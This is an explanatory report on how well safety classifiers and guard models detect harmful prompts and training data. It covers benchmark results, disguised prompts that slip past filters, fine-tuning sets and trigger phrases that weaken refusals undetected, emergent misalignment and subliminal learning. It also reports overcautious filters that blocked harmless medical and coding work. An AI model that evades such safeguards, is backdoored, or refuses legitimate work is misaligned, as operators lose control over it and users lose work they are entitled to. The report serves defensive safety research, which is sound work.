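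The results also cast doubt on how much a written policy helps. In a separate trial with four generalist models, Waibl and colleagues compared the short instruction with two longer ones, one of which listed the 11 harm categories. Three of the four models were less accurate with the list than with the short instruction, even though the test set follows those categories. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 89.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5%, so its detection score of 74.0% in the main prompt test understates its ability. A clear policy may be more useful for creating training examples and labels than for instructing a model that already recognises harmful content well.

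The scores may also be high partly because developers trained their models on the existing safety datasets used in the test, or on similar texts. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 97.9% of the harmful prompts from those datasets but 91.0% of those that the team wrote, and gpt-oss-120b caught 98.0% and 88.9%. Differences in subject may explain part of the gap, since the team wrote no prompts about harm to minors, one of the easier categories. Even so, about 90% is probably a safer estimate for new prompts than 95%.

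### What it costs

Detection at this level is cheap if a service has enough traffic to process many prompts together. On a GPU rented at $1.50 an hour, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 10.3 milliseconds per prompt, or about $4.30 per million prompts. The version with 0.6 billion parameters took 2 milliseconds, or about 80 cents per million, and its detection rate was only 2.2 percentage points lower. GPT-5.2 would cost about $490 per million prompts through OpenAI's paid service.

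The low prices depend on keeping the GPU busy. When Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B handled one prompt at a time on a faster, more expensive GPU, it cost nearly $130 per million, about twice the price of using gpt-oss-120b through a hosting company. Guard models have a clearer advantage in speed than in cost, since they were typically about five times as fast as generalists.

A classifier on someone else's servers can also change without notice. GPT-5.2's detection rate on prompts was 4.3 points lower than in a run about six months earlier, and Waibl and colleagues could not identify why. Most systems changed by less than two points.

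### Newer guard models

Several guard models from 2026 appear to match or beat the ones in the table at a similar or smaller size, but their developers ran the tests, and BELLS-O did not include these models.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two models from the company Astroware AI that classify only prompts. The company tested them on seven public benchmarks: OpenAI Moderation, Aegis, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat, SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and WildGuardTest. The smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100, higher than any other developer's open guard model in the comparison, including one with 27 billion parameters. On average, it missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The larger model, with 4 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 92.0 and flagged 3.5% of harmless prompts. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench contain only harmful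 prompts, so a classifier cannot produce false positives on them, which probably raises the average F1.

Astroware attributes the results largely to its training data. It wrote 46 policies with 2,940 subcategories, and for each harmful subcategory it generated harmful prompts and harmless ones on the same topic with similar vocabulary. The results support the claim that enough good examples can make up for a small model, but the company's own test is weak evidence that the method works outside these benchmarks.

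Mistral tested its 3-billion-parameter guard model, Shieldstral, on different text benchmarks from those used for HaloGuard, so the two models' average scores are not directly comparable. *Shieldstral* (2026) gives an average F1 of 84.9%. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, that ties with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which is nearly seven times as large, and is slightly ahead of Qwen3Guard-8B at 84.0%. Llama Guard 4 scored 69.1%.

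Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) claims the best average F1 among the guard models it compares, on public benchmarks covering general safety, several languages, attacks and harmless answers to risky prompts. The larger of its two models has 8 billion parameters. It gives a verdict with its first token and can then continue with an explanation if a reviewer wants one. Operators can add a category or change the scope of an existing one by editing the model's instructions.

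### Rules that were not in the training data

Mistral built a test of whether Shieldstral could apply rules that were not in its training data. Like ShieldGemma, Shieldstral answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether the text promotes violence.

For the test, Mistral drew up a new list of 12 broad classes of harm, divided into 26 subcategories and then into 52 narrow categories. It wrote one question for each of these 90 entries. A language model then rewrote harmless texts to fit particular categories. In one example, the original text asks whether people can control gravity with their minds. One rewritten version describes physical violence and another describes kidnapping. Shieldstral has to decide whether each version describes any form of deliberate physical harm. The correct answer is yes for the version about violence and no for the one about kidnapping.

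Because both texts are harmful, a classifier that answered yes to every harmful text would be wrong on half of such pairs and have an F1 of only about 67%. Shieldstral scored 91.3%. The Decoder reports 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and 91.8% for Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. In a validation test, training on similar pairs, generated to cover narrow categories, raised Shieldstral's F1 by 23.3 points.

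It is less clear how new the rules were. Mistral used different language models to generate the training and test texts, and none of the narrow test categories directly matches one from training. But 10 of the 12 broad classes have rough counterparts in the training data, so the test mostly measures whether Shieldstral can distinguish familiar kinds of harm in new ways. Mistral also designed the categories so that each text would fit only one, whereas real policies overlap and contain exceptions. Even the example is debatable, since many people would say that a violent kidnapping involves deliberate physical harm.

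### A classifier for nuclear weapons

Some policies are hard to write because the experts cannot share what they know. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

Anthropic and the NNSA tested a classifier for nuclear weapons prompts on generated examples, so the agency could correct mistakes without handing over secrets and no user's conversation had to leave Anthropic. NNSA staff first spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. The agency then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that distinguish weapons development from topics such as nuclear energy, medicine and policy, at a classification level that allowed it to share them. Anthropic turned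 the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and they repeated the process.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These three figures imply that roughly 73% of the test prompts were harmful. A set of 300 prompts would therefore contain only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that wrongly flags almost 4% of harmless prompts could still flag none of those 80. Anthropic also does not say whether the final test used new prompts or ones that had already guided the adjustments.

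Anthropic later ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic. The classifier flagged prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who were deliberately asking concerning questions and did not know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well on real traffic despite the false alarms about current events, but gives no error rates for this traffic. A detection rate would be difficult to obtain, because someone would have to search the unflagged conversations for harmful ones.

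### Clear cases and borderline ones

BELLS-O leaves out borderline content, such as a request for the symptoms of a particular poison, which might come from a worried parent, a novelist or a poisoner. Excluding such cases made the labels more reliable, so a miss is more likely to be a classifier error than a disagreement over what counts as harmful. The scores are good evidence of how often a system catches short, direct, harmful requests in English and how often it flags everyday ones, but they do not show how often it would refuse a legitimate question on a dangerous subject. Waibl and colleagues expect borderline prompts to raise the false-positive rates of both guard models and generalists, but they did not measure this. They did test disguised prompts, on which the dedicated detectors produced far more false alarms.

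Qwen3Guard labels each text safe, controversial or unsafe. The results in the table come from its strict mode, which treats controversial texts as harmful. In loose mode, which treats them as harmless, the detection rate of the 8-billion-parameter version falls from 94.9% to 82.3% on prompts and from 95.8% to 88.8% on answers. This version therefore labelled about 139 of the 1,100 plainly harmful prompts as only controversial. BELLS-O contains no borderline harmless texts, so it doesn't measure how often strict mode would wrongly flag them on a live service.

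Scores on other benchmarks are lower. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B's results on the BELLS-O prompts correspond to an F1 of 97%, while Mistral measured 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B on its text benchmarks. The two tests may have used different settings, but the 13-point gap suggests that clear cases are considerably easier to classify than the mix of cases in public datasets.

Supporters of the optimistic view can reply that public datasets contain many questionable labels. When Alibaba combined training data from several sources, some labels flipped between safe and unsafe under its own policy. It dropped some of those examples, about 10% of the data. Mistral removed examples whose labels conflicted with a language model's judgement. Astroware reviewed HaloGuard's remaining errors and concluded that most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks. If that is right, even a perfect classifier would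 score well below 100%. But Astroware was judging its own product, and operators who set a policy must settle the same disagreements that make the labels inconsistent.

Deployed filters can also flag far more than these tests suggest. The Decoder reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 sent 8–9% of the firm's tasks to a weaker model. That figure counts every rerouted benchmarking task, harmful or not, so it isn't a false-positive rate for ordinary users. The Decoder also reports that a medical physicist called Fable 5 unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear", and that other users said the filter treated the analysis of MRI scans as bioterrorism. The problem results partly from a deliberate choice by Anthropic, which tightened the filter after finding a safety issue and acknowledges that it has since blocked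 harmless coding tasks more often.

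## The case that classifiers respond to wording and policy labels more than to harm

The scores in the previous section may be accurate without showing that the classifiers recognise harm. A guard model might do well on a test because the harmful prompts resemble its training data and because the people who labelled them broadly share its developer's policy. Researchers can check the first explanation by rewording requests without changing their purpose, and the second by giving the same text to classifiers with different policies and comparing the verdicts.

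### Familiar style

Waibl and colleagues found an effect of wording while building their benchmark. An uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic harmful prompts, and in the first run Mistral's ministral-3b had the highest detection rate by a wide margin, about 97%. The team suspected that it was responding to the style of a related model, so they reworded the 380 synthetic prompts to sound less like Mistral's writing. Ministral-3b's detection rate fell to about 94%, while no other system's rate changed much. The drop equals about 33 prompts, or 9% of those reworded.

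This kind of style matters little for most systems. In the final prompt set, the typical system caught about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic prompts than of the rest. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was an exception, catching 77.4% of the synthetic prompts but only 41.9% of the team's handwritten ones. Haiku had helped to select the synthetic prompts, so the selection may have favoured prompts that it catches easily.

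### Harmless requests in unusual forms

Attackers often put a harmful request into an unusual form so that a filter will not recognise it. Waibl and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers still recognise what a user is asking for, so they rewrote 620 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from their prompt set in nine such forms. A harmless request kept its label in every form. They added three other collections of disguised prompts, which brought the total to 19,049, of which 1,945 were harmless.

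They ran 19 systems on these prompts, once each. Fourteen were generalists, and five were specialised detectors built to spot disguised or manipulative prompts. The median specialised detector wrongly flagged 50.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 14.2% for the median generalist. One of the five, Lakera Guard, also does content moderation. But the test did not include Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian or the other guard models that did well on plain prompts, so the 50.4% does not apply to them.

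These averages are weaker evidence because 836 of the harmless prompts are variations on a single sentence, but the gap remains without those prompts. On the team's own nine forms, the medians are 52.3% for the detectors and about 9% for the generalists. On a public dataset with 210 harmless prompts, the medians are 31.0% and about 16%.

Generalists also make more mistakes when prompts take an unusual form. The table compares each system's results on the original prompts and on the team's rewritten versions. The rewritten versions come from only part of the original set, so small differences in detection mean little.

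| System | Plain prompts: detection | Plain prompts: FPR | Rewritten: detection | Rewritten: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard (specialised detector) | 89.6% | 20.3% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.5% | 0.3% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 83.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.1% | 0.9% | 84.5% | 11.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 90.4% | 0.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 0.0% | 75.8% | 16.9% |

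Every system in the table flagged far more of the harmless requests after the rewriting, even though it hadn't made them harmful. Mistral Large 3 also missed about a third of the harmful ones. The generalists' false alarms were concentrated in two of the nine forms, where the median generalist flagged 16.8% and 43.5% of harmless prompts. On each of the other seven, it flagged 2.1% or less. The median specialised detector flagged more than 40% of harmless prompts on five of the nine forms.

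Most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positives came from the safety filter that Anthropic runs around the model, not from the model's own answers. When the filter stopped a request, the researchers counted it as a harmful verdict. Without those cases, Sonnet 4.6's average false-positive rate on all the disguised prompts would have been 3.5% instead of 14.4%.

Unusual wording can also hide harm from classifiers. When harmful prompts were written in one of the nine forms, the median system caught 11.6% of them, and 17 of the 19 systems caught fewer than half.

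Waibl and colleagues suggest that generalists draw on a broad understanding of the text, while many specialised classifiers rely on surface features that attacks tend to share. Their results fit this explanation, but they did not test it directly.

A company that sells a detector could reasonably object to the scoring, because its product is supposed to recognise attempts to get around safeguards. An operator might be happy to block every disguised prompt, harmless or not. Few people disguise harmless requests, so the operator would see far fewer complaints than a rate of 50.4% suggests. This defence doesn't explain why Lakera Guard flagged 20.3% of plain everyday requests, about 61 of 300. It is stronger for PIGuard, another of the five detectors, which caught 92.1% of attempts to hijack a model and flagged only 0.3% of harmless prompts. No generalist caught more than 69.2% of those attempts,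 but the generalists were at a disadvantage because the team asked them whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it was an attempt to take control.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) provides some evidence of this for content-moderation guard models. It found that Qwen3Guard's verdict depended more on how bluntly a request was worded than on what the user intended. When the researchers altered Qwen3Guard's activations so that a request looked blunter, the model became much more likely to flag it. They describe this as one intervention on one guard model, so it may not hold for others. The result suggests a reason for Qwen3Guard's high scores on plain prompts, since the harmful prompts in that test were blunt by design.

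### What larger models improve

If shallow understanding is the problem, more capable models should do better. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models from the same developer on all the disguised prompts. The table gives the percentage-point change from the older or smaller model to the newer or larger one.

| Newer or larger model | Compared with | Change in detection | Change in FPR |
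|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | −11.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Ministral 14B | 0.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | −4.1 | −3.4 |
| Ministral 14B | Ministral 3B | −6.3 | −19.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | −7.0 | −10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +18.5 | +3.6 |

In five of the six pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also missed more harmful prompts. A model that had become less likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not, would show the same pattern. This may be what happened with GPT-5.4, whose detection rate fell slightly more than its false-positive rate. It is a weaker explanation for Ministral 14B, whose false-positive rate fell by about three times as much as its detection rate. The models return only a yes or no, so nobody can adjust their thresholds to compare them at the same false-positive rate.

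The result for the sixth pair is less clear because the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the prompts, usually refusing to answer. The main figures exclude those prompts. If a refusal counts as a flag, the larger model's advantage in detection shrinks to 11.1 points and the difference in false alarms nearly disappears.

### The 2025 result and its revision

An earlier benchmark from the same research centre, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, reached a simpler conclusion. Its title refers to the idea that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Tests in January and February 2025 compared six generalist models with five specialised products on 990 plain prompts, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised prompts.

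The paper combines each system's results into a score from 0 to 1. Half of the score depends on avoiding false alarms on plain harmless prompts, a quarter on catching plain harmful prompts, and a quarter on catching disguised harmful prompts. The general models scored from 0.825 to 0.926, with GPT-4 highest, and the specialised products scored from 0.646 to 0.820. The highest-scoring product, Nvidia's NeMo, was itself a general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt.

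LLM Guard failed most strikingly, clearly responding to a prompt's disguise rather than its harm. It caught about 80% of the disguised harmful prompts but almost none of the plain ones, and in nine of the 11 harm categories it caught no plain prompts at all.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the products, since some of them are sold to detect disguises rather than harmful content in general. The authors reply that a filter in real use has to deal with both. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage because it helped label the prompts, although two human reviewers checked the harmful and borderline ones. But the score favoured specialised detectors in one way, because it left out disguised harmless prompts, on which they later did worst.

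Waibl and colleagues, who share an author with the earlier paper, say that their results "refine rather than confirm" it. They tested newer guard models trained for content moderation, and the best of these matched the best general models on plain prompts. General models still did better on disguised prompts, where no specialised detector combined a high detection rate with an acceptable number of false alarms. In the six pairs above, newer general models mostly reduced false alarms rather than widening the gap as predicted in the earlier paper. The 2025 result is therefore no longer evidence against specialised classifiers as a group, but it is still evidence against the products tested.

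Another failure in the 2025 results has more to do with policy than with wording. All six generalists caught every plain CBRN prompt, but they caught only 3% to 30% of the prompts in the "expert advice" category. Llama Guard 4, a specialised model, caught 47%. These prompts broke the benchmark's rules, but the generalists were instructed only to label prompts as harmful or not, and they mostly labelled these as not harmful. Each category had about 30 prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between "expert advice" and CBRN is too large to be due to chance.

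### The same sentences under seven systems

A larger test of policy differences comes from Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They collected 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training, and ran seven systems on individual sentences. Four were filters for pre-training data:

- Hatebase, a list of slurs, mostly racist and misogynist
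- the Shutterstock list of sexual vocabulary, which Google's researchers used to clean a well-known web dataset
- a fastText classifier for toxic text from the Dolma dataset
- HateBERT, a BERT encoder with further training on posts from banned Reddit communities.

The other three were guard models of about the same size: Meta's Llama Guard 3, the academic model MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. The team counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdicts as unsafe.

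The guard models often disagreed. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.604, but Llama Guard's kappa was only 0.340 with MD-Judge and 0.301 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock list, which only matches sexual words, agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (0.498 and 0.504) better than Llama Guard did. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any of the guard models.

This counts against the view that guard models have moved well beyond word lists, but it doesn't prove that they work by matching words. A sentence with explicit sexual vocabulary often is sexual content, which both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard can flag under their policies. The sample also contains a large share of sentences that at least one filter had flagged, which affects every kappa. The figures could be quite different on an ordinary sample of web text.

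Different policies probably explain much of the disagreement. Stranisci and colleagues looked at 257,210 sentences that none of the filters had flagged. Each guard model called between 3,921 and 10,800 of them unsafe, or 1.5–4.2%, but they did so for different reasons:

| Guard model | Most common reasons for flagging a sentence that every filter passed |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Intellectual property (34.7%), privacy (33.9%), indiscriminate weapons (6.7%) |
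| MD-Judge | Representation and toxicity (75.1%), socioeconomic harms (11.8%), information and safety (9.9%) |
| Qwen3Guard | Non-violent illegal acts (24.0%), politically sensitive topics (22.8%), sexual content (19.7%) |

The filters' policies do not cover privacy, intellectual property or politics, so missing such content is not a failure of recognition. It still matters to a developer who assumes that a "toxicity filter" removes harmful text in general. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that MD-Judge flagged as toxic or demeaning. This is stronger evidence of a recognition failure, because three of the filters target that kind of text. But nobody has checked all of these sentences by hand, so some are probably false positives.

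### Mentions of identity groups

The audit's main concern is that the systems flag text about some groups of people more often than text about others. Stranisci and colleagues identified sentences that mention people of a particular gender or regional origin and compared how often each system flagged them. These are the rates for four of the groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
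|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three guard models and the Shutterstock list flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones. They also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Hatebase flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, which the team attributes to a lack of transgender-related terms in Hatebase's list of slurs.

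These rates are much higher than they would be for ordinary text because they cover only the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This selection also makes the groups hard to compare. A larger share of the transgender mentions contained a word from the Shutterstock list, so more of them may have come from pornography or adverts for sex work. If so, a guard model could flag them more often without reacting to the word "transgender" itself.

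Differences in how often sentences about each group contain a word from the Shutterstock list could account for most of the gaps in Qwen3Guard's flag rates. Suppose a guard model flags 80% of sentences that contain a listed word and 10% of the others, whoever they mention. It would flag 44% of the cisgender mentions and 64% of the transgender ones, close to Qwen3Guard's actual rates of 43.6% and 68.3%. It would also flag 43% of the mentions of men and 53% of those of women, against actual rates of 42.1% and 56.5%. The 80% and 10% are assumptions, so the calculation shows only that this explanation is possible.

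Flag rates were highest for mentions of Central America. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of them, compared with 26.2% for other regions combined, and Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%. But the Shutterstock list flagged 99.3%, so nearly all of these sentences contained a sexual term. They probably came mostly from one narrow kind of web page, so they are weak evidence of how the systems treat an ordinary sentence about Guatemala.

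The audit is good evidence that the Shutterstock list and the guard models tend to flag the same groups more often within this sample, but weaker evidence that they do so because of the group mentioned. A more direct test, which the audit did not include, would change only the identity term in each sentence and check whether the verdict changed.

### What people would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two annotators whether they would remove the document for each of 500 of the sentences. They could also describe the harm of keeping or removing it. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guard models flagged.

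Taken at face value, these figures mean that about nine in ten flags were wrong. The Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and Qwen3Guard labeled it controversial. One annotator wanted to keep the sentence because removing it would take health information away from people with the condition. All three guard models flagged a partisan sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, but an annotator would have kept it as a political viewpoint.

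However, the figures tend to overstate how often each system would be wrong in ordinary use. The team deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and a system is more likely to be wrong about those. Suppose annotators would keep 95% of disputed flagged sentences and 50% of undisputed ones. If a fifth of flagged sentences were disputed in ordinary use, annotators would keep 59% overall. If nine-tenths were disputed in the sample, they would keep about 90%. The true proportions are unknown.

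The annotators also disagreed with each other. Both were linguistics undergraduates on an internship, and they gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they were about equally strict, those figures imply that each would have removed about 17% of the sentences. Both would have removed the same 9% or so, and they would have split on another 15%. The share of the whole sample kept therefore depends heavily on how split votes are counted. It would be about 91% if a split counted as "keep" and about 76% if it counted as "remove".

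Some of the annotators' reasons also conflict. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences presented sex workers as goods, but marked 22 similar sentences to keep because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both concerns are reasonable, but a developer would have to choose between them to write a consistent rule.

The team also ran the guard models outside their intended use, which is classifying messages in a conversation. It gave them single sentences from web pages as if a user had typed them. An advert pasted into a chat has no clear purpose, and the model does not receive the rest of the page. The annotators also had a different task from the guard models. They considered whether a document should stay in a collection of training text, while the guard models classified whether a message was safe under their own policies.

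A developer can reply more broadly that its policy does not have to match an annotator's judgement. A homework service for children may want to block adverts for cannabis sweets or sexual services even if a linguistics student would leave them in a web archive. If the policy forbids such adverts, the classifier is right to flag them. Stranisci and colleagues found that annotators most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information (76 sentences), but safety policies are meant to exclude some practical information.

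This reply is sound, but it also supports part of the sceptic's case. If a flag is correct only under a particular policy, a detection rate also holds only under that policy, and a high score is much less informative to an operator with different rules. For example, Qwen3Guard's score on plain harmful prompts drops by more than 12 points between its strict and loose modes.

The reply also doesn't justify every kind of difference. A policy can forbid adverts for sex work, but it would be hard to defend one that flagged a harmless sentence because it mentioned a transgender person. An operator can check for this fairly easily by running the classifier on pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

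## The case that harm in fine-tuning data cannot always be read from the text

A classifier that applied its policy perfectly could still pass fine-tuning data that makes a model less safe. The classifier checks what an example contains, but a company that offers fine-tuning needs to know how the model will behave after training on it. Supporters of this view hold that an example can look harmless to any reader and still weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

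Text that looks harmful can also make a model safer. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, point out that examples in which a chatbot refuses a harmful request tend to have this effect. A filter that checked only the prompts would delete these examples.

### Openly and implicitly harmful examples

An openly harmful example typically pairs a dangerous question with a helpful answer. An implicitly harmful one contains nothing that an ordinary content policy forbids, but training on it makes the model more willing to comply with harmful requests. In *GradShield*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested filters on both kinds. They mixed 100 harmful examples with 1,000 ordinary conversation summaries and fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what each filter let through. They then asked the model 100 harmful questions. The table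 shows how often it answered without any of the usual refusal phrases.

| Filter | Openly harmful questions and answers | Milder harmful conversations | Implicitly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| No filter | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard worked well on the openly harmful set, so a text classifier can stop this kind of attack. OpenAI's moderation service did much worse. It also did badly when the team replaced the summaries with news, mathematics or science questions. With those replacements, the model still answered 52% to 98% of the harmful questions.

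One likely reason is that a few remaining examples can cause most of the harm. In *BELLS-O*, OpenAI's service caught 69.9% of harmful answers. If it caught a similar share here, about 30 of the 100 harmful examples would have stayed in the training data. A filter that detects 70% of harmful examples may therefore prevent less than 70% of the harm.

After Llama Guard filtered the implicitly harmful set, the model still answered about half of the questions. These figures are averages over five runs that varied a lot, so the difference between Llama Guard's 53% and the moderation service's 29% could be due to chance. The drop from 75% to 29% is less likely to be. Hu and colleagues also found that the implicitly harmful examples had moderation scores similar to those of harmless text, yet filtering with the same service gave substantial protection, possibly because it removed a few influential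 examples. Text filtering reduced the harm from this set but did not prevent it.

The milder conversations are weak evidence that any filter works. Without filtering, the model answered only 16% of the questions, and a difference of five points on 100 questions could easily be due to chance.

### How GradShield estimates an example's effect

GradShield scores each example by its estimated effect on the model's safety, whatever the text contains. In principle, a developer could measure that effect by training the model twice:

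harmfulness of x = safety after training without x − safety after training with x

The result is positive if the model is safer without the example. Computing it exactly for a file of 10,000 examples would require 10,000 extra training runs, so GradShield approximates it with gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, showing how a quantity changes when that parameter increases slightly.

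GradShield first needs a measure of safety that changes smoothly with the parameters. Models trained to be safe often begin a refusal with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", and begin a compliant answer with "Sure". GradShield gives the original model a harmful question and computes

S = z_I − z_Sure

where the two terms are the logits for those words as the first token of the answer. A higher S means that the model leans more towards refusing. GradShield then computes the gradient of S, which shows which parameter changes would make refusal more likely.

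For each fine-tuning example, it also computes the gradient of the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the example's answer. Training moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss, which is opposite to this gradient. The score is

score(x) = g(∇L(x)) · ∇S

Here ∇L(x) is the loss gradient, g is the training software's adjustment to it, and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. A positive score means that training on the example would push the model away from refusing.

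Suppose a model had only two parameters and the gradient of S were (3, −1). An example with an adjusted loss gradient of (0.5, 0.2) would score 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.3, so training on it would reduce safety. An example with (−0.1, 0.4) would score −0.7, so training on it would make the model slightly safer. Both scores would be the same whether or not the examples contained alarming words, as long as the gradients were the same.

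The approximation assumes small training steps and becomes less accurate as training gets longer. It also relies on one harmful question to represent safety in general. Hu and colleagues tried ten different questions and found that scores from a single question correlated at 0.92 with the average from the other nine. When they began the harmful answers with "I can help" to mislead the safety measure, filtering still reduced the share of answered questions from 100% to 7%.

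GradShield sets its threshold by checking whether the scores look like one bell-shaped group or two. If there are two, it places the threshold between them. Otherwise, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the average. It then trains and tests the model again, and adjusts the threshold if the model is still unsafe or has become worse at the customer's task.

This filtering works less well when most of the file is harmful. When 50% of the examples were harmful, the model still answered 26% of the harmful questions after one round of filtering and 1% after a second. When 90% were harmful, it still answered 25% after two rounds. A competent text classifier could probably reject such a file easily if the examples were openly harmful, as they were in this test.

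### Harmful sets with nothing to flag

Hu and colleagues used one implicitly harmful set, while Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, collected a wider range of harmful training sets from published research. Some make a model unsafe only when it is given a particular instruction or trigger phrase. Others contain encoded harmful text, contain flawed software, or hide a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones. They fine-tuned OpenAI models on eight such sets through the company's own service and confirmed that all eight attacks worked.

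OpenAI's moderation service flagged no examples in most of the sets. The two sets with the most flags both drew on HelpSteer, an ordinary public dataset. The service flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer's examples, including a passage that calls death "a funny thing". In the set that hid harmful examples among HelpSteer's, it flagged none of the harmful ones. HelpSteer was one of the study's five harmless training sets, so a provider that judged sets by their number of flags would have rejected HelpSteer before most of the harmful sets.

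Egler and colleagues deliberately chose attacks that evade moderation, so these results don't measure how often harmful files evade it in practice. The strongest support for the argument comes from sets in which even a perfect reader would find nothing wrong. Coded text is weaker evidence, because a reader who works out the code can find the harmful content, and a better text classifier might too.

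### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the original experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned several models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

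In the control sets, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. The same sort of flawed code could thus be dangerous or safe to train on, depending on the reason given for it. A classifier that looked only at the code could not tell the two sets of insecure code apart, but one that read the whole exchange might.

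Egler and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and confirmed that the resulting model answered harmful requests. They also included the educational version among their harmless datasets. The replication supports the original result on one of the models where the effect had been strongest, but doesn't show how common the effect is across models or kinds of data.

Emergent misalignment is only partly an example of harm that cannot be read from the text. A good programmer can see the security flaws in the code, and a developer could build a classifier to find them. A moderation policy about violence, hate and sexual content does not cover these flaws, so a classifier may miss them more because of its policy than because they are hard to detect. But nobody could easily have told from the code that training on it would change a model's answers on unrelated subjects.

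### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a stronger example because the training text can consist only of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned an animal.

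Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Nief and colleagues reproduced it with more animals but found that it depends heavily on how the student learns. They used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × BA

W₀ is a table of original parameters, and B and A are two much smaller tables. α controls the size of the change, and the rank r sets how many numbers the small tables contain. For an original table with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

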